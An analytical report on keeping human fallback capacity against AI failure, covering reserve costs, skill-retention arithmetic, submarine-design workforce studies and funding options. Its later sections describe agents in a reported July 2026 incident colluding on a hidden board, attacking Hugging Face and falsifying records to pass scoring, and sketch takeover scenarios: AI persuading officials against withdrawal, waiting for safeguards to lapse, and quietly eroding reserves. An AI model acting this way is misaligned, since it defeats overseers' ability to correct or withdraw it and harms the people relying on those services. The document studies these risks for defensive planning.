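| Standby pay | A $2,000 retainer for each reservist | $300,000 |
| Practice time | 12 paid days for each reservist | $450,000 |
| Duplicate equipment | Computers, phones and forms for 200 people | $100,000 |
| Testing | Two unannounced drill days for all 200 | $100,000 |
| Efficiency given up | One day in 20 without AI for the 50 regular clerks | $140,000 |
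| Total | | $1,090,000 |

The total is 36% of what the insurer now spends on clerks, but less than 2% of what it spent before AI. Paying 150 clerks to wait full time would cost $9 million a year. Reservists are cheaper because another employer pays most of their wages. But that employer has to release them when the insurer calls, and it may refuse if it has lost its own AI at the same time.

Some functions can't use reservists. NATS would have needed about 200 extra people on the roster all summer, at about £54,000 each, because flight data would have gone out of date before reservists could travel in. Keeping black-start plants and nuclear operators ready is much cheaper relative to output, adding about 2% or less to the cost of electricity.

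### Why reserved practice gets dearer

A simple rule for keeping staff in practice is to reserve a share of their tasks for unaided work. Suppose a task takes one hour with AI and g hours without it, and staff do a share s of tasks unaided. The average time per task is then

(1 − s) × 1 + s × g = 1 + s(g − 1).

If staff do a share s = 5% of tasks by hand, the firm needs 20% more labour time when AI makes people g = 5 times as productive, and 95% more when g = 20, because staff could do more with AI in the time each manual task takes. Setting a share of hours instead requires much less extra labour. If staff spend a share h of their time working unaided, the firm needs 1/(1 − h + h/g) times as much labour, which can never exceed 1/(1 − h).

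| Speed-up from AI (g) | Extra labour if 5% of tasks are unaided | Share of hours this takes up | Extra labour if 5% of hours are unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 21% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 95% | 51% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 495% | 84% | 5.2% |

A person's skill presumably depends on how much they practise. Reserving 5% of working time for unaided work gives each person about 90 hours of practice a year, however capable the AI is. A rule that reserves a share of tasks instead makes people practise more each time the AI improves, whether or not they need to. Park and colleagues tested a rule under which people do 20% of tasks unaided. If AI made work 20 times faster, that rule would require almost five times as much labour as using AI for every task.

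The formula assumes that all tasks are alike, that the firm sells as much as before, and that people work unaided as fast as they did before AI. If staff are out of practice and take twice as long, the extra labour at a speed-up of 20 rises from 95% to 195%. The formula also leaves out the fees the firm saves by not using the AI, and any extra mistakes people make.

The extra labour looks smaller when compared with the workforce before AI. A firm that once had 100 workers needs 20 at a speed-up of five, or 24 with the 5% task rule. At a speed-up of 20, it needs 5, or nearly 10 with the rule. The rule never adds more than 5 workers to this firm, but it almost doubles the firm's labour bill when its competitors have cut their workforces to 5.

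Simulator practice produces nothing to sell, so the extra labour is s × g instead of s × (g − 1). But a simulator can skip the routine cases, and if an hour on it teaches as much as k hours of ordinary work, the extra labour is s × g / k. With s at 5%, k at 4 and a speed-up of 20, that is 25%, compared with 95% for real work, before the cost of building the simulator. Simulator practice takes less labour than real work whenever k is above g/(g − 1), which falls from 1.25 at a speed-up of five to about 1.05 at 20.

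A firm could also rotate each employee onto an AI-free team for one month in 20, or have everyone work without AI for one day in 20. Both take 5% of working hours, but the monthly rotation leaves people without practice for 19 months at a time. People lose half their gains in accuracy on physical skills after about six and a half months without it, so frequent short sessions are probably better, although clerical skills may fade at a different rate.

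None of these methods keeps enough people. If AI makes staff 20 times as productive and then becomes unavailable, even a perfectly practised workforce can deliver only 5% of normal output. Under the 5% task rule, it would deliver almost 10%, because the firm employs nearly twice as many people. Delivering much more than that requires a reserve.

### Keep the skill or rebuild it?

The alternative to keeping people in practice is to let the skill go and pay to rebuild it when someone needs it. Gan and Gan, and Singh, Ghosh and Dai, include the cost of keeping staff in practice in their models of AI, but they invent the figures. Studies of submarine design give actual prices. Shipyards go years without a new class of submarine to design, and their customers have to decide whether to pay the designers in between.

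In a 2005 study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, RAND estimated that employing about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen would preserve naval design skills for about £15 million a year, or £75,000 per person. This group would be roughly a quarter of the 750 people needed at the busiest point of a new design. Some specialities need only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering need about two dozen each. The people who lead a design take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a yard can't quickly replace them.

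Britain had already gone without such a core before the Astute class, and needed about 100 people from Electric Boat to recover. By 2009 the Astute contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, according to figures RAND cited in its later review of the programme. The first Astute boat came 16 years after the first boat of the previous class. Keeping a core of 200 people for those 16 years would have cost £240 million, which would have been worthwhile if it had prevented about 18% of the overrun.

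Nobody can show that avoiding the gap in submarine building would have prevented the delays and extra costs, because the programme had other problems. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, and the ministry cut its staff there from 50 to four. The new design software needed far more adaptation than expected, and building began before the drawings were ready. RAND concluded that the ministry should have allowed for the gap in its estimates, but not necessarily that it should have avoided the gap. The trade press still links the gap to the overruns. Scott, in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, blames lost knowledge and skills for some of the later delays and costs. Calibre Defence's *SDR* puts the cost of all seven boats at £12.2 billion, but also lists inflation, design changes and trouble with suppliers among the causes.

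The American study is more useful for choosing between keeping a workforce and rebuilding it, because it compares both options for the same job. In 2007 RAND modelled the design of a new missile submarine, which would start in 2014 and take 15 years. Each of the two American yards that design nuclear submarines could either keep extra designers until the work started or let them go and rebuild the team later.

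| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra people during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total cost, including the gap, if the yard keeps them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if it rebuilds the team | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Delay if it rebuilds the team | About 3 years | About 7 years |

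The staffing numbers in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) include people the yards needed anyway for other work. Rebuilding would cost more at Newport News mainly because that yard would have less other design work by then, and so fewer experienced people to train recruits. RAND warned that its estimates were not precise enough for a budget. The yards, which stood to receive the money, supplied the data on hiring and productivity, but RAND checked their figures against those of other shipyards.

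RAND assumed that the Navy would certainly want another submarine, whereas a firm that keeps people in reserve against the loss of AI may never need them. At Electric Boat, spending $600 million to keep the design team during the gap cuts the later design cost by $1 billion, from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion. If the need were uncertain, this would save money on average only if the chance of needing the design were above 60%. At Newport News, spending $900 million saves $3 billion, so the chance would have to be above 30%.

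These thresholds would be too high for most essential services, because a submarine can arrive three years late and a water supply can't. If K is the cost of keeping the skill, R the extra cost of rebuilding it and H the harm done in the meantime, keeping it is worthwhile when

K < p × (R + H).

The insurer's reserve costs $1.09 million a year. If there is a 2% chance of needing it in any year, the reserve pays for itself only if it would prevent at least $55 million in harm and rebuilding costs each time it is needed. A reserve for a payments network would probably prevent that much, but one for a small insurer might not.

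Designers also need work to keep up their skills. RAND's British study considered upgrades to existing boats, designs that nobody would build, and unmanned underwater vehicles. Upgrades mostly exercise skills in electronics, and concept studies occupy only 25 to 50 people, who never find out whether their design would work. The cheapest American option was to start the real design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, which would have cost another 17% less at Electric Boat and 22% less at Newport News. Its main drawback was that the design might be out of date by the time the first boat went to sea.

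Keeping designers doesn't protect the rest of the supply chain. The Navy started designing what became the Columbia class before 2014, but in 2024 it said the first boat would be 12 to 16 months late, partly because a supplier had delivered the generators late. In RAND's 2007 survey, eight of 32 suppliers showed more than one sign of risk, such as an ageing workforce. An insurer that keeps its clerks could have a similar problem if the surveyors who assess damage for it no longer work without AI.

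### Why firms keep too little

A firm pays the whole cost of its reserve, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose each of ten banks could keep a manual payments team for $3 million a year. Each team would prevent an average of $10 million a year in losses, but only $1 million of those losses would have fallen on the bank itself. No bank would pay for a team, although each team would prevent losses of more than three times its cost.

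Competition makes this worse. Suppose a firm's labour cost 100 before AI and its other costs are 40. If AI makes staff 20 times as fast, the firm's total cost is 45, or about 50 if staff still do 5% of tasks without AI. A rival that skips this practice can charge about 10% less, and customers won't notice until the AI fails.

Few workers would pay for this training either. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1964 that employers have little reason to pay for skills that staff can take to another firm, and that workers pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. That makes sense for workers when the skill will raise their pay later, but a skill that is useful only when AI is unavailable adds almost nothing to their pay in a normal year.

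In theory, a firm that can still operate in a crisis could charge enough then to cover years of preparation. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, regulators held the wholesale electricity price at its legal maximum of $9,000 a megawatt-hour for most of four days. Generators that could run made a fortune, but many owners hadn't protected their plants against the cold. They may have thought such a freeze was too unlikely to prepare for, or expected the government to step in. Customers would probably also resent a bank that charged hundreds of times its normal fee for a payment during a crisis.

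### Who could pay?

Governments have dealt with the same problem elsewhere by making everyone contribute, or by paying for the capacity themselves.

Customers can pay for fallback capacity through tariffs, as Texans do for black start in their electricity bills. This works because every user of the grid has to contribute, so no supplier can undercut the others by leaving out the charge. The same approach would suit water, power and payment networks, whose charges regulators already supervise. It would be harder in software, where customers can buy from a firm abroad.

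**Licence holders.** Nuclear plants must train their operators at their own expense. Other licence holders share the cost of a common reserve. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress required the owners of tankers and oil terminals to keep crews and equipment under contract to respond to a major spill. Oil companies set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which keeps ships and staff ready for its members. Banks could share a reserve of payments clerks in the same way, as long as it was big enough to serve all of them at once.

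Taxpayers are the natural source of money when the benefit is too widespread to charge particular people or companies for it. Under the Maritime Security Program, for example, the US government pays the owners of 60 American-flagged cargo ships more than $5 million a year per ship to make them available to the military in a war or emergency. The ships carry ordinary cargo the rest of the time, so their crews stay in practice and customers pay most of the cost. But the government has to keep funding such programs through many years in which nothing goes wrong.

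**AI suppliers.** The EU makes technology companies that it designates as critical to the financial system pay for their own supervision. The money pays for inspectors, not standby staff, but it is a precedent for charging suppliers for a risk that their customers share. A 1% charge would raise $100 million for every $10 billion of AI sales, enough for about 14,000 reservists at the insurer's cost per head. Suppliers would pass much of the charge on to customers, but at least the heaviest users would then pay the most. Suppliers would probably resist, because they would be paying to make it easier for customers to leave them. The charge would be hard to collect from firms that run open-weight models on their own machines.

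### The case against paying

Most standby capacity is never used, and the money spent on it could instead go toward making failures rarer or shorter. NATS might have avoided most of the disruption in 2023 with an earlier phone call. A second supplier, a larger stock or a simpler program may also be cheaper than a trained team.

Paying for capacity doesn't guarantee that it will work, and a buyer who can't test it at full scale may be paying mainly for reassurance. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay the drug manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions about $628 million, mostly to reserve space for making Covid-19 vaccines. The following year, contamination at its Baltimore plant spoiled millions of doses. Shared reserves can also be too small for the emergencies they are meant to handle. When the Deepwater Horizon oil well blew out in 2010, skimming vessels recovered only about 3% of the oil.

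Some skills are also cheap to bring back. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, after satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, and started again in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. The gap did little harm, partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

That suggests keeping only enough experts to train others, which would be cheaper than a full reserve. Ten experts, enough to rebuild a workforce of 100 in a little over two years, would cost $2 million a year at $200,000 each. They would not help in the first week of an outage, so a grid or a hospital would still need people who are ready to work immediately. But for work that can wait a year or two, such as designing new products or auditing old accounts, a few teachers who still do the job without AI may be the only reserve worth paying for.

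## Could human fallback restrain an AI that acts strategically?

An AI system acts strategically when it chooses its actions with people's likely responses in mind, including the chance that they will switch it off. If such a system tried to avoid being withdrawn, a firm might not get the year or two it needs to rebuild a skill from a few remaining experts. No published evidence shows a current system acting this way for months in pursuit of power, so most of the argument concerns systems that may never exist.

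### How dependence could give an AI a hold

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that training may produce some AI systems that seek influence. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless, because that is the best way to gain influence. Christiano calls many systems failing together a correlated automation failure. Once society had automated so much that it could not recover from such a failure, the influence-seeking systems could gain more from a breakdown than from behaving well.

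Christiano thinks such a breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disturbance would push others outside the conditions they were trained for. He doubts that unaided people could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. He added in the comments that he thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe.

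Fallback capacity would be a large part of that effort. Suppose an AI system keeps influence worth V if it behaves well, gains G if it seizes control, and loses everything if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is q, seizing control pays only when

q > V/G.

This is the AI's counterpart to the operators' rule of weighing p × L against C. If V/G is 0.4 and a working fallback cuts q from 0.6 to 0.2, the system does better by behaving well. These figures are invented, but they show how a fallback could make people safer even if they never use it.

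Under the same rule, a system that expects its operators to switch it off permanently has a V close to zero, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. If operators withdraw AI on slight suspicion and never bring it back, they lower V as well as q. The deterrent is stronger if withdrawal is usually temporary and systems that pass an inspection return to work.

Dependence on an AI system also protects it when it misbehaves, even without open conflict. Operators may leave it running if they would lose more by switching it off than by tolerating its misconduct. A fallback makes this less likely by reducing the losses from a shutdown.

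*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that could happen without a scheming AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Countries that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and often listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

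Fallback capacity solves only part of this problem. It keeps people able to remove an AI system, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend when they ask whether delegation is reversible in practice. But reservists who practise one day a month pay little tax on that work, and a government has little reason to listen to them until it needs them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts of gradual change and notes that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Regularly withdrawing AI systems for drills would be an interruption, though a week's drill would hardly slow the trend.

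### The AI may act before the fallback is ready

In July 2026 a group of AI agents organised itself faster than many companies can switch to manual work. OpenAI was running a hacking test with agents that it meant to keep separate. Some of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours. About two and a half days after the first message, agents on the board began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. By comparison, Colonial Pipeline took about three days to start running some of its lines by hand.

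A strategic AI could also choose when to act. Suppose three safeguards, one of them the fallback, are each out of order on 10% of days, independently of one another. If an accident happens on a random day, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are out of order. But an AI that could observe them and wait would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing such a day within three years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵).

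That example assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that the effectiveness of layered protections against AI failure depends on how correlated their failures are. Cold weather made the black-start plants in Texas fail together, and a strategic AI might deliberately cause safeguards to do the same.

Operators can shorten the delay by using part of the fallback every day. If people already handle a tenth of payments by hand, the urgent ones can go to them at once. If a function can stop safely, operators can halt the AI first and bring in staff afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people usually have to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene, but automatic limits can cut a system off before anyone understands what is wrong. Unannounced drills make it harder to predict when the fallback will be weak, provided that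 the AI does not schedule them.

Where harm begins within seconds, none of this helps much, and operators need the automatic protection that Bainbridge recommended.

### It may weaken the fallback or hide the need for it

An AI that manages an organisation's budget could weaken the human fallback without sabotaging it. It could recommend cutting a reserve team that had not been used for three years, and managers might find the advice sensible. Some managers would make the same cut without any AI, so nobody could tell from the decision alone whether the AI had a hidden motive. An AI could also let manuals go out of date or report that a failed drill had gone well. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power companies in 2015 hindered the recovery much more openly.

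Operators can protect a reserve by keeping it out of the AI's reach. People would decide its budget, keep its manuals on paper or on isolated computers, and write the drill reports. This is easy for one team but becomes harder as AI takes over more of the organisation, because even an honest manager then gets most information through AI. Christiano adds in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people now usually have to understand a task quite well before they hand it to AI, but AI may come to do the work of understanding it too.

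The July incident gives some evidence that agents will tamper with records. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scoring system pass them anyway. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained a false entry, which made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. The examples it saw were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring system and did not seem to be considering human investigators, but a person reading the same records could have been misled.

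The investigators also depended on AI to find out what had happened. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running in the test. They acknowledged these weaknesses, but a government deciding whether to withdraw a model might need an answer in hours. A few people who can read such records without AI would be a useful fallback, although they could check only a sample.

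Outside investigators need access as well as skill. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, defined the period METR could study, and could remove confidential details from its report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms too restrictive and proposed a law giving investigators compulsory access after serious incidents, like the access US accident investigators have after a plane crash.

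### How close was the July incident to a takeover?

The agents cooperated more than many people expected. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A group is harder to stop if its members will accept losses to help one another. Most of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined the attack quickly, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

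Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). To her, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating by single agents known six months earlier. She suggests that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. The company would hand them more and more of its work, and governments and armed forces might by then depend fully on its systems. She expects agents to be capable of setting up the hidden operation within about six months.

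Cotra's percentage is an impression, and the agents were still a long way from the scenario she describes. They were trying to pass a test, and they had not found a general way to cheat the scoring system by 13 July, when METR's study period ended. Activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Cotra herself says they were not trying very hard to be secretive or to plan for the long term. One commenter listed several ways AI might take over and thought most would not be available within six months.

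But METR did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The incident therefore supports the assumption that agents can coordinate without permission, but it provides little evidence about whether they would resist being withdrawn from a power grid or a bank.

Fallback capacity would matter most at the last step of Cotra's scenario. If armed forces and ministries could run without the company's systems, whoever controlled those systems would have much less power over them. At the earlier steps, the company itself would need the fallback capacity to monitor its computers and halt its research without using the agents under suspicion.

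### It may persuade people not to use the fallback

A working reserve is useless if the people in charge decide not to use it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against human persuaders in text conversations about British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared the change with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

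AI moved opinions by about 13 points and elite debaters by about 8, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win bonuses. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to charity.

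The experiments used short conversations, typically 14 minutes long, with people who had little to lose. A plant manager deciding whether to shut down a dangerous system has a job at stake, as well as colleagues and written procedures to consult. AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. Still, the experiments show that an expert human arguing for withdrawal could lose a text debate to an AI arguing the other side.

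The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People deciding whether to withdraw an AI could therefore limit it to a short written statement, or exclude it and meet in person.

They could also change who has to agree. Suppose five officials each have a 70% chance of ordering a justified withdrawal, and an AI's arguments reduce that to 57%. If they decide independently, the chance of a withdrawal changes as follows:

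| Rule | Without the AI's arguments | With them |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must agree | 84% | 63% |
| Any one official can order it | 99.8% | 98.5% |

The drop of 13 percentage points is only illustrative, because the experiment it comes from measured changes in opinion rather than decisions. Officials who all talk to the same AI may also change their minds together. Letting any one official order a withdrawal also makes mistaken withdrawals more frequent. If each official wrongly orders one in 2% of months, the group will do so in almost 10% of months, or about once a year. That may be tolerable if a fallback keeps the function running, but few organisations could accept it without one.

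People might refuse to withdraw AI even if it never argued with them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would have no other options, and the system could stop them anyway. By then most actors in the world would be AIs that did not want the change reversed. Fallback capacity can help only if people keep it and use it long before that point.

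### Rivals may overtake those who switch off

Christiano expects that some states may really slow AI down, but that they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least power. They therefore regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, and note that the more value people lose by following a rule, the greater the incentive to get around it.

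This is a strong argument against doing without AI permanently, but a weaker one against keeping a fallback. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 2% a year without AI while the other grows by 10% with it. After ten years the first is less than half the size of the second. A country that uses AI as freely as its rival but switches it off for one month, and falls to 60% of normal output, loses about 3% of a year's output. It also has to pay for its reserve all the time, though this costs little if most reservists have other jobs.

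The harm from falling behind also depends on why a country withdrew its AI. If the country withdrew a dangerous system that its rival still uses, the rival may be gaining output while losing control of the system. But the rival's government may not believe the warning, or may think the danger affects only the other country's version. Rivals could agree to suspend a dangerous model at the same time, and each would accept this more easily if it had a working fallback. Each would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

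Firms face the same pressure and are less able to absorb losses. A bank that halts its AI for a month may permanently lose customers if its competitors keep using theirs. A regulator can remove much of this disadvantage by ordering every bank to suspend the same system, but this works only if enough banks can operate without it.

### A reduced economy may be too weak to fight

A country running on its fallback may have to defend itself against an opponent at full output, either another state or an AI that controls its own factories. The resources it could spend on defence would shrink by more than its output. Suppose a country normally produces 100 units and spends 40 on essentials such as food, power and health care, leaving 60 for everything else, including defence. If output falls to 60, essentials still take 40 and only 20 remain. Output has fallen by 40%, but the amount left after essentials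 has fallen by two-thirds.

The fallback might also perform worse than planned, because it is most likely to be needed at a bad time. Christiano expects automation to fail at moments such as a war, when a reserve that can run ports and railways in peacetime may lose many of its members to the army.

A country can reduce this weakness by withdrawing only the systems it suspects and using its reserve to replace them, while keeping ordinary automation and any AI it has good reason to trust. Defence plans could also say which industries get staff first. Allies whose systems still work could supply goods, as France and Morocco supplied electricity to Spain. An AI opponent would also need power, parts and repairs, so people who could isolate substations or stop deliveries by hand could cut its output as well as protect their own. But if the opponent is another state with secure factories and an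 AI that obeys it, the country with the reduced economy would probably lose a long war of production.

### An AI with other sources of power does not need the economy's dependence

An AI that controlled weapons or a government's police would not have to be indispensable to resist human control. Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in a comment on Christiano's post that its wording misled readers into picturing a takeover without robot armies. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant, but that he expected people to lose control before any army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail.

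Spare clerks and paper forms would not restrain such a system, but people in some other jobs would. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have always been limited because they need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If people still hold those jobs, an AI or a would-be dictator has to win them over. Keeping people in those jobs is therefore also a kind of fallback capacity, though it is valuable more for their judgement than for their output.

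Sienicki and Sienicki stress that intelligence alone does not give an AI power, since it also needs things like computing power, money, tools and cooperation from people. Most of these come through the work that people give it. A company that can run its control room or accounts department without an AI can keep it out of them, or take away its access at the first sign of trouble. A fallback therefore limits some of an AI's other routes to power, but it does nothing about computers or weapons that the AI has already obtained elsewhere.

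### What fallback provides at three levels of capability

How useful a fallback is depends on what the AI can do. The levels below are a simplification, because a system could be strong in one respect and weak in another.

| The AI can | It still needs | What a fallback provides |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive its operators or cause harm in one place, without planning against a withdrawal | The operators' computers and permission to work | Prevention: people can switch it off on weak evidence |
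| Coordinate many copies, hide its activity and persuade officials | Data centres, electricity and repairs that people control | Time to find the copies and repair or replace the system |
| Supply, defend and repair itself | Nothing that people can withhold | Survival of some basic services, if it leaves them alone |

Fallback capacity is most useful at the first level, where operators can switch off the AI without its resisting and the main obstacle is the cost of doing so. Most systems that companies now use for everyday work are at this level, and ordinary drills prepare operators well for withdrawing them. The July incident suggests that some agents already have part of the second level's ability to coordinate, but not its long-term planning.

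At the second level, switching off one copy no longer ends the danger. The fallback has to last while investigators find the other copies, check which records they can trust and decide whether any model is safe to restart. Australia's advice to run essential services in isolation for three months suggests what operators may be able to manage. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 took less than three weeks in June, but it addressed a known technique, and the model was not resisting anyone. Nobody knows how long it would take to repair or replace a model that had been hiding its behaviour. If it takes a year, a three-month fallback will only delay the choice between restarting a dangerous system and letting services fail.

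The time that human fallback provides may also keep a recoverable disaster from becoming permanent. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of about a tenth of the world's population from which humanity can eventually recover, and "existential" for harm from which it never can. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions could add up, weakening society until one event causes a catastrophe. A region with working water, power and communications could survive that event and help its neighbours, as long as people there still controlled those services.

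At the third level, a fallback no longer restrains the AI because people have nothing left to withdraw from it. Villages with hand pumps and hospitals with paper records might keep going for a while, but only as long as the AI did not attack them or take the land and energy they needed. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential outcome even if people survive in material comfort, so keeping essential services running would not be enough to avoid one. Fallback capacity has to restrain an AI before it reaches this level, by making it easier for people to refuse it the access and resources it would need to get there.
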